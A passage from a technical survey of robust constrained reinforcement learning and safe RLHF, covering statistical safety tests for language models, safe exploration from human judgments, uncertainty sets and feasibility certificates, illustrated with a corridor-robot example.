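The trained model then answers the prompts in the second group. A t-test turns the costs of these answers into an upper bound on the model's true average cost. If this bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model, and otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which the designer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

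Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% bound. But the trials were not fully independent, because their training data came from the same pool. Every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

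They also compared the method with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, with one trial at each of five values of τ. Both methods met the limit at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met it at −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with the rest tied. It rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

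The guarantee covers one learned cost function. The safety test measures the average of that function accurately but cannot detect an error in the function itself. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin in the t-test is about 2% of a standard deviation, and adding prompts shrinks it further, no matter how badly the cost network misjudges some kind of answer. If the designer of the corridor robot learned a cost of 0.3 for corridor 2 when the true cost is 0.4, scoring more trips with the learned cost would only increase confidence in the wrong number. The comparison by GPT-4o-mini is the only evidence here that does not depend on the learned cost, but it does not check the answers against a limit.

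Comparisons show only which of two answers to a prompt is more harmful, so the learned costs would fit them equally well if a constant were added to every cost. This makes even the meaning of a cost limit of zero uncertain. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

### Keeping every training step safe

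A model can also be unsafe during training, when people have to read its answers to judge them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits. Its method works directly from yes-or-no judgments, without learning a reward or cost network. Each limit is a minimum harmlessness score, and the safety margin is the policy's expected score minus that minimum.

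Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, starts from a policy that is known to be safe and repeats four steps.

1. Evaluators judge whether individual answers are acceptable. A link function, which the designer must know, relates the probability of a "yes" to how far the answer's score lies above or below the minimum. Inverting it turns the share of "yes" judgments into an estimate of the safety margin. The algorithm then subtracts an allowance for sampling error.
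2. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and evaluators compare the answers before and after each change. The comparisons show which directions improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Each pair of answers uses the same random seed, so that most of the difference between them comes from the change in parameters.
3. The algorithm chooses a direction that increases helpfulness plus η times the sum of the logarithms of the margins, where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary.
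4. The step is short enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy stays safe, including the slightly changed ones in the second step. The proof assumes that near the boundary some direction always increases all the small margins at once. They also prove convergence to a near-optimal policy. The number of judgments needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε⁸ for small ε, which is about 100 million at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

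The experiments compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a method that adjusts weights on the limits during training. The simulated tests had six states, three actions and three limits, and ran for 2,000 steps with ten random seeds. The language-model test used a model with 3 billion parameters but trained only an add-on with eight parameters, for 300 steps with three seeds.

| Test | Method | Unsafe training steps | Smallest margin |
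|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, low noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.052 |
| Simulated, low noise | ZPGPD-HF | 66.6% | −0.118 |
| Simulated, high noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.048 |
| Simulated, high noise | ZPGPD-HF | 68.9% | −0.179 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 |
| Language model | ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 |

In the language-model test, ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94. ZPGPD-HF averaged 2.86 over its safe steps, so part of its lead came from unsafe policies. Staying safe during training also required a large amount of feedback. The batch sizes imply about 157 million judgments per run, all simulated from existing reward and cost networks.

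The statistical allowance covers sampling error around one fixed harmlessness score for each limit, but not systematic leniency among evaluators. Suppose the link function is the standard logistic curve and an answer's score is 0.1 below the minimum. Evaluators should then accept it 47.5% of the time. If they accept it 52.5% of the time, the algorithm estimates a margin of +0.1, and asking more evaluators will not correct the mistake. In the language-model test, leniency of about 0.6 percentage points would cancel the smallest margin. The experiment could not reveal this weakness because the simulated evaluators followed the assumed link function exactly.

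### Extending the guarantees to a set of costs

A designer can combine these statistical tests with an uncertainty set, such as the set of all cost functions that fit the human comparisons almost as well as the best one. If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, the usual measure of misfit is a convex function of the weights, so this set is convex. When the weights fit too badly, the gradient of the misfit gives a cut, just as the planner gives one for the expert-consistent set.

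The only change needed to the held-out test of Chittepu and colleagues is then that the model must pass it under every cost function in the set. The test for each function doesn't have to be stricter, because the algorithm can return a model that breaks the limit under some function in the set only if the model wrongly passes the test for that function, which happens with probability at most δ. The designer must choose the model without looking at the test prompts, so any search for violated limits during training has to use the training prompts.

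In Chen and colleagues' method, the uncertainty set could describe the evaluators' errors. A designer who believes they accept unsafe answers at most 5 percentage points too often can subtract 5 points from each observed share before inverting the link function. The step-size rule would need a similar allowance because it relies on comparisons by the same people. A 5-point allowance would disqualify a starting policy only slightly safer than the limit, so training could not begin.

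## Prior bounds and whether a safe policy exists

As an uncertainty set grows, fewer policies satisfy the robust constraint, and beyond some size none do. Data alone rarely keep the set small enough. In the grid experiment by Huang and colleagues, only an assumed prior bound of −1 to 1 on every feature weight limited how bad the unknown terrain could be.

### Costs without an upper bound

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot has no upper bound on the cost of corridor 1, and the limit is 0.5. Sending one trip in a thousand through corridor 1 breaks the limit if that corridor's cost exceeds 500, which the designer cannot rule out. The same argument works for any share of trips above zero, so the robot has to avoid corridor 1 altogether.

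Recession directions make this precise. A direction u is a recession direction of U if, for every c in U, the function c + tu also belongs to U for every t ≥ 0. Under these functions, a plan x costs

> Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) + t Σ u(s, a) x(s, a)

If the second sum is positive, the cost grows without limit as t grows. Every robustly safe plan must therefore satisfy

> Σ u(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ 0 for every recession direction u

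For corridor 1, u is (1, 0, 0) and the condition is x₁ ≤ 0. If finitely many linear inequalities describe U, any plan that meets the condition has a finite worst-case cost.

Missing bounds are more damaging when the dynamics are random. If the unknown terrain in the grid had an unbounded safety cost, any policy with a chance of slipping into it would be unsafe. If every policy carried that risk from the agent's starting point, no policy would be robustly safe.

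A safe policy can exist even when the set is unbounded. Suppose the designer knows only that the three corridor costs add up to 1, so the set includes functions with negative costs. Shifting cost from any corridor to any other is then a recession direction, and the conditions force all three shares to be equal. The even split costs 1/3 under every function in the set and earns 6. Requiring costs to be nonnegative makes the set bounded. The worst-case cost of a plan is then its largest share, so the robot can split its trips evenly between corridors 1 and 2 and earn 8.

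When U is unbounded, the worst-case oracle may find no worst function, so the cutting-plane loop needs a small change. The oracle can instead return a recession direction u with Σ u(s, a) x(s, a) > 0, and the loop then adds the cut Σ u(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ 0, which every robustly safe plan satisfies.

### What a prior bound is worth

Suppose an audit shows that corridor 2 costs at most 0.4, and the designer assumes that each of the other two costs at most B. As with any box, only the upper ends of these ranges matter. With a limit of 0.5, the robust constraint is

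> B(x₁ + x₃) + 0.4x₂ ≤ 0.5

Corridor 3 has the same bound as corridor 1 but earns less, so the robot never uses it. If B is at least 0.5, the robot can safely make at most a fraction 0.1/(B − 0.4) of its trips through corridor 1, and each of those trips earns 4 more than a trip through corridor 2.

| Bound B | Share of trips through corridor 1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6.67 |
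| 2 | 6.25% | 6.25 |
| None | 0% | 6 |

Halving B from 2 to 1 adds 0.42 to the reward, while halving it again to 0.5 adds 3.33. Evidence about corridor 1 therefore adds little to the reward until it brings the bound close to the limit.

The audit of corridor 2 matters more than the value of B. Without the audit, all three costs can reach B at once, so every plan has a worst-case cost of B. The plans are then all safe if B is at most 0.5 and all unsafe otherwise.

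### A test for one limit

For a single limit, the designer can find out whether a robustly safe policy exists without searching for one. Such a policy exists exactly when the lowest worst-case cost of any plan is at most d. When U is convex and compact, the minimax theorem described earlier gives, with costs in place of rewards,

> minₓ max_c Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) = max_c minₓ Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

On the right-hand side, the agent sees the cost function before choosing a plan, so that side is at most d exactly when, for every c in U, some plan costs at most d under c. A robustly safe policy therefore exists if and only if there is a safe policy for each cost function in the set.

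A policy that is safe under one cost function may be unsafe under another. Suppose the three corridor costs are non-negative and add up to at most 1.5. The lowest is then at most 0.5, so at least one corridor is safe under each cost function. No corridor is safe under all of them, because any one could have a cost of 1.5. The test still guarantees that some policy is safe under every cost function, and the even split is one such policy, since its cost is at most 1.5/3 = 0.5.

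In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) also ask, for convex problems in general, when the solvability of every instance implies that the robust problem has a solution. The implication can fail if the uncertainty set is not convex. In a version of the earlier two-action example with costs of (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a limit of 0.4, each cost function has a safe action, but no single policy is safe under both. If the designer adds the blend (0.5, 0.5), under which no policy is safe, testing each cost function separately correctly shows that the robust problem has no solution.

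A single cost function in U with no safe policy proves that the robust problem is infeasible, whether or not U is convex. This infeasibility certificate is easy to check, because anyone with a planner can compute the lowest achievable cost under that function. To search for a certificate, the designer can solve

> maximise (1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) v(s)
>
> subject to v(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair, and c in U.

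The constraints keep v(s) at or below the lowest discounted total cost achievable from state s. The program optimizes over c and v together, and it is linear if U is a polytope. If its optimal value exceeds d, the optimal c is a certificate that no robustly safe policy exists. Otherwise, such a policy exists.

The test also shows how large an uncertainty set can be while a robustly safe policy still exists. For the earlier example, with nominal costs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.4, the nearest cost function under which no corridor costs less than 0.4 is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which adds 0.1 to corridor 2 and 0.3 to corridor 3. A robustly safe policy therefore exists as long as the half-width of an equal-sided box is at most 0.3, the radius of a Euclidean ball is at most 0.316, or the total deviation is at most 0.4. *Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data*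 (2014) calls such a threshold the radius of robust feasibility and derives a formula for it when both the coefficients and the limits are uncertain.

### Several limits at once

With several limits, checking that each can be met separately does not show that one plan can meet them all. Suppose the robot also has a limit on battery use. The slower corridors are longer, so the energy costs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and both limits are 0.25. Corridor 3 meets the collision limit and corridor 1 meets the energy limit. But the average of the two costs is 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 for the three corridors, so every plan has an average cost of at least 0.3. A plan that met both limits would have an average cost of at most 0.25, so no plan meets both.

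The general test uses weights in the same way. Under limit i, the cost must be at most dᵢ for every cᵢ in a convex compact set Uᵢ.

1. A plan is robustly safe exactly when its largest excess over any limit, under any allowed costs, is zero or less.
2. The largest of several excesses equals their largest weighted average, with non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to 1.
3. The pairs of weights and weighted costs wᵢcᵢ form a convex compact set, and the weighted excess is linear in them, so the minimax theorem applies again.

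A robustly safe policy therefore exists exactly when, for every choice of weights and every cᵢ in Uᵢ, some policy satisfies

> Σᵢ wᵢ Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ

One set of weights and costs that no policy can satisfy is an infeasibility certificate.

Knowing that errors in different limits are linked does not make more policies feasible. For example, the designer may know that crowding raises either the collision costs or the energy costs, but never both. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that a joint uncertainty set can be replaced by its projection onto each constraint without changing which solutions are feasible. Each limit must therefore hold in its own worst case, even if these worst cases never coincide. Links between the costs of different corridors within one limit do help, as the total-deviation set showed.

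### When the master problem has no solution

The cutting-plane loop can certify, without a separate test, that no robustly safe plan exists. Any such plan would satisfy all the cuts, so the designer can stop if the master problem has no solution.

Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the errors in the nominal corridor costs can add up to 0.5. This total exceeds the threshold for total deviation, which is also 0.4, so no policy is robustly safe. The loop first proposes the nominal plan (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the oracle adds the whole error to corridor 2. The second candidate is (0.6, 0, 0.4), and the oracle adds the error to corridor 1. The third is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the oracle adds the error to corridor 3. After this third cut, the master problem has no solution.

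A linear-programming solver can prove this by returning weights on the constraints. Here, a weight of 0.3 on the first cut and 0.7 on the third gives

> 0.3 · (0.6, 0.8, 0.1) + 0.7 · (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.45, 0.45)

Every corridor costs at least 0.45 under this blend, so the blend is a certificate that no safe policy exists. It also shows the designer which assumptions to re-examine, since the excess comes from possible errors in corridors 2 and 3. If an audit showed that corridor 3 costs at most 0.4, the problem would be feasible, because the robot could always use that corridor.

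Suppose the problem is infeasible and U is closed and bounded. Let v* be the smallest worst-case violation that any plan can achieve. If the loop's tolerance is below v*, the master problem becomes infeasible after finitely many cuts. This is because every candidate violates the limit by at least v*, so the loop can never accept one, and the earlier termination proof rules out an endless run. If the tolerance is above v*, the loop may instead return a plan that slightly breaks the limit.

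### Why learned costs need a scale and a zero

A limit of 0.5 near-collisions per trip has a clear meaning because the cost counts near-collisions. A cost learned from human choices may have no such unit. Grand-Clément notes that replacing a reward r with αr + β, for any α > 0 and any β, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. We therefore can't infer α or β from an optimal demonstrator's behaviour. Comparisons don't determine β either, as was the case for the language models.

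Under an absolute limit on cost, no policy is robustly safe if the designer keeps every possible offset. The vector (1, 1, 1) is then a recession direction of U, and because the entries of x sum to 1, the cost of every plan grows without limit in that direction. If the scale is unknown, the cost function itself is a recession direction, so the same problem arises whenever every corridor has a positive cost.

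The offset also matters to an agent that maximises its worst-case reward. In the earlier example of two routes, the top route earned 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second, while the bottom route earned 90 under both. If we add 30 to both routes under the second reward, the bottom route is still better under that reward. But the worst-case returns become 100 for the top route and 90 for the bottom one, so the agent switches to the top route.

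Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, encountered this problem when they treated a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. They assume that a designer with true weights w tests a written reward in a training environment. The probability of writing a given reward is proportional to

> exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β measures how good the designer is at the task. They prove that adding a constant vector to all the features in training leaves the inferred distribution over w unchanged. Since the worst case does depend on such shifts, they have to choose an offset before they can plan cautiously.

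In their main example, a robot trained on grass and dirt later encounters lava. Training included no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the designer might have written, and all lava weights explain the written reward equally well. As with the unknown terrain in the grid, only the prior limits how bad lava can be.

Two measurements are enough to determine the scale and the offset. Suppose people's comparisons, analysed with a suitable model of choice, give the three corridors relative scores of 5, 2 and 0. If the designer counts near-collisions and finds 0.6 per trip in corridor 1 and 0.1 in corridor 3, each point adds 0.1 to the cost and a score of 0 corresponds to a cost of 0.1. The cost of corridor 2 is therefore 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Any error in the two counts also affects this estimate, so the designer should include their error ranges in U.

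Another solution is to ask evaluators for absolute judgments. Chen and colleagues ask whether an answer is acceptable, which locates the limit directly, and their link function sets the scale. Lindner and colleagues' method needs no normalisation, because safe demonstrations constrain the cost weights and the limit together, and multiplying both by the same positive number does not change the set of safe policies.

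Restricting every weight to a range such as −1 to 1 keeps the worst case finite but does not give the cost a physical meaning, so a cost limit of 0.5 could correspond to any number of collisions.

### Tighter bounds

When no policy is robustly safe, the obvious remedy is to shrink the uncertainty set, but the guarantee then depends on the smaller set containing the true reward. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* lists among the method's basic assumptions that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true data lie in the chosen set.

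In the corridor example with the audited corridor 2, a designer who assumes B = 1 sends one trip in six through corridor 1. If that corridor's true cost is 2, the plan's worst-case cost is 0.667, a third over the limit. Assuming B = 2 would have kept the plan safe and lowered its reward by only 0.42, so it makes sense to try a generous bound first and see how much it lowers the reward.

Guarding against the worst case sometimes barely worsens ordinary performance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimised a cantilever arm made of thin bars for one main load, and found that a stray force a tenth as large could make it give way more than 3,000 times as much as the main load did. A design that allowed for stray forces reduced this to 1.003 times, and it was only 0.24% worse under the main load. The two designs differ so much because the problem has many nearly optimal solutions, and ordinary optimisation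 tends to pick one at the edge of that group. Planning problems with many equally good routes may behave similarly, but the corridor robot has no such alternatives.

A softer option is to limit the damage if a bound is wrong. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, require performance to deteriorate in a controlled way when the data fall outside the set. For the corridor robot with B = 1, the designer could require that the plan's cost rise by at most 0.1 for each unit by which corridor 1 exceeds its bound. This caps corridor 1's share at 10% and lowers the reward from 6.67 to 6.4. If corridor 1 has a cost of 2, the overrun is 12% instead of 33%.

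### Limits relative to a baseline

If people already accept the risks of an existing policy z, the designer can require the new policy to be at most ε worse:

> Σ c(s, a) (x(s, a) − z(s, a)) ≤ ε for every c in U

This constraint is always feasible for ε ≥ 0, since x = z satisfies it however large U is. The unknown offset cancels because it adds the same amount to both policies' costs, but the scale still matters unless ε is zero. With a limit of the form "at most 10% worse than the baseline", the scale cancels and the offset does not.

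Suppose the baseline always takes corridor 2, all three costs lie between 0 and B, and ε is 0.1. In the worst case, corridor 2 costs 0 and corridor 1 costs B, so the robot can take corridor 1 at most 0.1/B of the time. It earns 6.4 when B = 1 and 6.2 when B = 2, whereas the absolute limit of 0.5 allows no policy in either case. The lower end of a cost range now matters, because overestimating the baseline's cost would make the new policy look safer by comparison.

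The safety that the relative limit guarantees depends on the baseline. If corridor 2's true cost is 0.9, the new policy can have a cost of 1.0 and still meet the limit. A designer who switches to a relative limit because the absolute one was infeasible has therefore weakened the safety requirement, even if the solver now returns a policy.

Research on bandits, which are learning problems with a single state, calls problems with relative limits "conservative bandits". In these problems, according to *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the agent's cumulative reward must stay within a fixed fraction of the baseline's. Good early results can therefore offset bad later ones. The paper instead sets an absolute limit on the policy's expected cost in every round.

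### Minimising the worst violation

The designer can also keep the absolute limit and look for the policy that exceeds it by the least:

> minimise t
>
> subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d + t for every c in U,

along with the flow equations and x ≥ 0. This always has a solution when U is bounded. In the infeasible example with a total deviation of 0.5, an even split between corridors 2 and 3 has a worst-case cost of 0.45, so t is 0.05. The certificate (0.6, 0.45, 0.45) proves that no policy can guarantee less.

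People have to decide whether an overrun of 0.05 is acceptable. Minimising the violation does not always help them choose between policies, either. If all three corridors can have a cost of up to 1, every plan has the same worst-case cost and therefore the same violation.

Adding constraint violations to the objective as a penalty is riskier. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that an earlier method of this kind, by John Mulvey, Robert Vanderbei and Stavros Zenios, can produce solutions that break the constraints even in the scenarios the designer listed.

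Problems with uncertain dynamics involve a similar compromise. The main guarantee in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the optimal policy stays within every limit by a known margin. Without that assumption, the algorithm can guarantee only that the worst violation is at most ε, and the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴. A designer who cannot accept any violation would have to lower the limits by ε first, which may again leave no feasible policy.

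### Staying feasible while learning

An agent that learns by acting faces the feasibility problem from the start, when its uncertainty set is largest. Pacchiano and colleagues assume a known bound on the cost parameters and one action that is known to be safe. Always taking that action satisfies the pessimistic constraint, so the agent has at least one admissible policy in every round.

The corridor robot with an audited corridor 2 is in this position. With B = 2, it can send one trip in 16 through corridor 1 from the start. If the cost recorded on each corridor 1 trip lies between 0 and 2 and averages 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.85 after 100 trips through corridor 1, or about 1,600 trips in total. The robot can then raise corridor 1's share of trips to 22%. A full algorithm needs slightly wider bounds because it checks them repeatedly.

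This works only because the limit applies to the policy's expected cost. If each action had to meet the limit on its own, the robot could never try corridor 1. The safe action's cost, c₀, must also be below the limit, τ, and the bound on lost reward that Pacchiano and colleagues prove grows as 1/(τ − c₀).

When the transition probabilities are unknown too, the pessimistic problem may reject even the baseline at first. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, therefore run the baseline for a number of episodes before they attempt anything else. They assume that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost. The baseline passes the pessimistic test after a number of episodes of order

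> H³S²A / (C − C_b)²

ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, C the cost limit and C_b the baseline's cost. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a slack of 1, this is 1.6 million episodes before constants. Halving the slack quadruples it. In a simulated test with three states, the algorithm ran for 200,000 episodes in each of five runs without exceeding the limit.

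*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) starts exploring in the first episode. The agent mixes a strictly safe policy with a new one, and treats the new one as if it had the highest possible cost L. If the safe policy costs β and the limit is α, its share λ has to satisfy

> λβ + (1 − λ)L ≤ α

For the corridor robot, with β = 0.4, L = 2 and α = 0.5, the new policy's share is again 1/16. The cutting-plane algorithm repairs an unsafe candidate in the same way, but uses the candidate's computed worst-case cost instead of the prior bound.

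Robots with continuous states and actions need a different kind of prior bound. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that without prior knowledge the safety problem is ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy. They start from an approximate model of the dynamics, such as a simulator, and an envelope around it with width proportional to a known number B. They assume that at least one policy stays below the limit by a margin Δ under every model in the envelope. A designer would have to verify this robust feasibility assumption for each robot.

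Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume that the agent already has a safe policy, called a policy prior. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the policy prior from then on. The agent takes the action if the total is below the limit, and otherwise follows the policy prior.

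The corridor example illustrates the rule, although its uncertainty is in the costs rather than the dynamics. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.5 per trip corresponds to a discounted total of 5. Always taking corridor 2 costs a discounted total of at most 4, and each trip through corridor 1 costs at most 1. The robot may start with corridor 1 because the total would be at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is within the limit. If that trip costs the full 1, a second could bring the total to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4 = 5.14, so the robot takes corridor 2 instead. If the first trip costs only 0.2, the total after a second would be at most 4.34, so the robot may use corridor 1 again.

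Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit on expected cost. The proof requires the true dynamics to lie within the prior set of models, so the guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the gap between simulator and reality. A wider set is more likely to contain the true dynamics, but less likely to have a policy that is safe under every model in it. If no such policy exists, the designer needs a better simulator or more recorded data before the robot can start to learn.

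## Learning when the dynamics must be estimated

The flow equations in the cutting-plane loop require the transition probabilities. A designer who does not know these probabilities has to estimate them from recorded moves, so the plan then depends on uncertain dynamics as well as an uncertain cost.

### Costs indexed by a parameter

In 2022, Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a model with a continuum of cost functions. A parameter y ranges over a closed and bounded set Y of m-dimensional vectors. Each y has its own cost function c_y(s, a), with values between 0 and 1, and its own limit u_y. The policy must satisfy

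> expected discounted total of c_y ≤ u_y for every y in Y.

If y represents something the designer does not know about the cost, the functions c_y form an uncertainty set and this is the robust constraint. For the underwater drone mentioned earlier, y could consist of the salinity, the temperature and the strength of the current, so m would be 3.

The parameter y can also be a place or a time. For example, a ship may have to keep its pollution under a limit at every point y of a bay. The mathematics is the same, but a ship that breaks the limit at one point does pollute that point, whereas a drone that breaks its limit for one y runs out of power only if y describes the actual water.

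### Choosing a policy and a transition model together

Their first algorithm, SI-CRL, uses a fixed set of recorded moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It requires finitely many states and actions and treats the reward and every c_y as known functions.

1. Estimate each transition probability by P̂(s′ | s, a), the share of recorded moves from (s, a) that led to s′.
2. Put an interval of half-width w(s, a, s′) around each estimate. The confidence set contains every transition model whose probabilities all lie in these intervals.
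3. Choose a policy and a model from the confidence set together, so that the policy meets every limit under that model and earns as much as possible.

The half-width of the confidence interval is the smaller of two statistical bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that depends only on the number of recorded moves. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a narrower interval when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, which helps with rare accidents. With 10,000 moves and an estimate of 1%, the half-width is 0.014 under Hoeffding and 0.005 under empirical Bernstein if each bound may fail 5% of the time.

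Planning with P̂ alone can fail because sampling errors in P̂ can leave no policy that meets all the limits, even if one exists under the true dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove that the confidence set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − 2|S|²|A|δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the failure probability of each bound. When the set contains the true model, any truly safe policy is also a solution of step 3.

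Step 3 multiplies two unknowns, the transition probability P′(s′ | s, a) and the visit frequency x(s, a). SI-CRL replaces their product with a single unknown z(s, a, s′), the discounted frequency of moving from s to s′ by action a. Writing d_y = (1 − γ)u_y for the limit on the scale of x, the problem becomes:

> maximise Σ r(s, a) z(s, a, s′)
>
> subject to Σ c_y(s, a) z(s, a, s′) ≤ d_y for every y in Y,
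>
> (P̂ − w) x(s, a) ≤ z(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + w) x(s, a) for every s, a and s′,
>
> Σ z(s′, a, s″) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ z(s, a, s′) for every s′, and z ≥ 0,

where x(s, a) is short for the sum of z(s, a, s′) over s′, and P̂ and w belong to the same triple. Everything is linear in z. The solution gives both the policy, as x(s, a) divided by the total for state s, and the model, as z(s, a, s′)/x(s, a).

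The algorithm then runs the basic loop on this program, starting with a single y and stopping once no limit is exceeded by more than a tolerance η. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program can have 10 million unknowns instead of the earlier 10,000, although the designer can drop any next state known to be impossible.

If the program has no solution after some number of cuts, then with high probability no safe policy exists, because if one did, the true model would have supplied a solution. Finding a solution does not prove that a safe policy exists, since the solution may rely on a model that is too favourable.

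### How many rounds the loop takes

The earlier termination proof packed balls into the space of plans, so its bound grew exponentially with the number of state-action pairs. The proof for SI-CRL packs boxes into Y instead. It assumes that the costs and limits change by at most L per unit of distance in y, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

1. Suppose the solution in round t exceeds its limit by more than η at the parameter y_t. The same solution meets the limits at all parameters from earlier rounds.
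2. Let β be the most that a plan's excess can change per unit of distance. Then y_t is more than η/β away from every earlier parameter.
3. Boxes of side η/β around these parameters therefore do not overlap, and a set of width W has room for about (Wβ/η)^m of them.

The exponent is m because halving the boxes' side length doubles the number that fit along each of the m coordinates. Zhang and colleagues use β = 2|S|²|A|L/(1 − γ). For a unit square with 8 states, 4 actions, L = 1, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, their bound is about 260 billion rounds.

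The factor |S|²|A| appears to be unnecessary. The entries of z sum to 1, so if every cost changes by at most some amount, the average cost changes by no more than that amount. This gives β = 2L/(1 − γ), the value used in the same paper's analysis of its second algorithm, and lowers the bound to 4 million rounds. A third parameter would raise the bound to 8 billion rounds.

A regular grid over Y with the same spacing needs a similar number of points. Zhang and colleagues therefore concede that SI-CRL has no theoretical advantage over naive discretisation, which imposes the limits at every point of a fixed grid and solves a single program. They suspect their bound is loose. The bound is still useful when a few parameters describe the uncertainty, but not when every state-action pair has its own uncertain cost, because m is then as large as the number of pairs.

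Finding the worst y can also take exponential time. If every c_y(s, a) is concave in y and u_y is convex, the number of gradient steps needed to reach the worst y does not grow exponentially with m. Otherwise the paper uses random search, which evaluates many random points and keeps the worst. In the example above, the guarantee requires a point within 0.0005 of the true worst case in each coordinate. A 95% chance of finding such a point takes about 3 million random points with two parameters and about 3 billion with three.

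### How much data it takes

The next table gives the number of recorded moves SI-CRL needs to come within ε of the optimal reward and of every limit with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms. These numbers apply when the loop solves the program exactly.

| Source of the data | Recorded moves |
|---|---|
| Equally many from each pair, at most two possible next states | \|S\|\|A\| / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
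| Equally many from each pair, any number of next states | \|S\|²\|A\|² / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Pairs drawn at random, the rarest with probability ν_min | \|S\|\|A\| / (ν_min ε²(1 − γ)³) |

The second row follows from the first if we replace each move in the model with a binary tree of extra states, so that the agent reaches its next state through a series of two-way branches.

None of the bounds depends on Y. The cost functions are known for each y, so the same estimates of the dynamics can be used for all of them, and a continuum of limits needs no more data than one. Zhang and colleagues tested the bounds on a problem with two states, two actions and one parameter, repeating each run 30 times. The policy approached the optimum as the dataset grew, and the amount of data required varied with γ and ν_min at about the predicted rates.

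The proof of the third bound requires every state-action pair to appear in the data, but the paper defines ν_min as the smallest positive probability, which excludes pairs that the data never cover. This matters for safety because SI-CRL uses optimistic assumptions about whatever it has not observed.

### Pessimistic about costs, optimistic about dynamics

The policy from SI-CRL must meet the limit under every cost function but under only one transition model, and the algorithm can choose the most favourable one. For example, suppose that a near-collision is a state with a known cost of 1, and that each trip through corridor 1 leads to it with an unknown probability p. The costs of the other corridors are known, and we ignore discounting within a trip. The designer has records of 738 trips through corridor 1, 60% of which involved a near-collision. By Hoeffding's inequality, p lies between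 0.55 and 0.65 with 95% confidence.

| Value of p in the plan | Best plan | Planned reward | Cost if p = 0.6 | Cost if p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (optimistic) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 7.6 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 (estimate) | (0.333, 0.667, 0) | 7.33 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| 0.65 (pessimistic) | (0.286, 0.714, 0) | 7.14 | 0.386 | 0.4 |

The optimistic plan breaks the limit of 0.4 for every p above 0.55, so it is unsafe almost everywhere in the confidence interval. A plan based on the estimate alone breaks it only if p is above 0.6. With 100 times as many recorded trips, the interval is a tenth as wide and the optimistic plan's largest overrun falls from 10% to less than 1%.

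If nobody had ever driven through corridor 1, the interval for p would run from 0 to 1, so the optimistic plan would set p to 0 and send the robot that way on every trip. By contrast, the worst-case agent of Huang and colleagues stayed out of terrain that its expert had never crossed.

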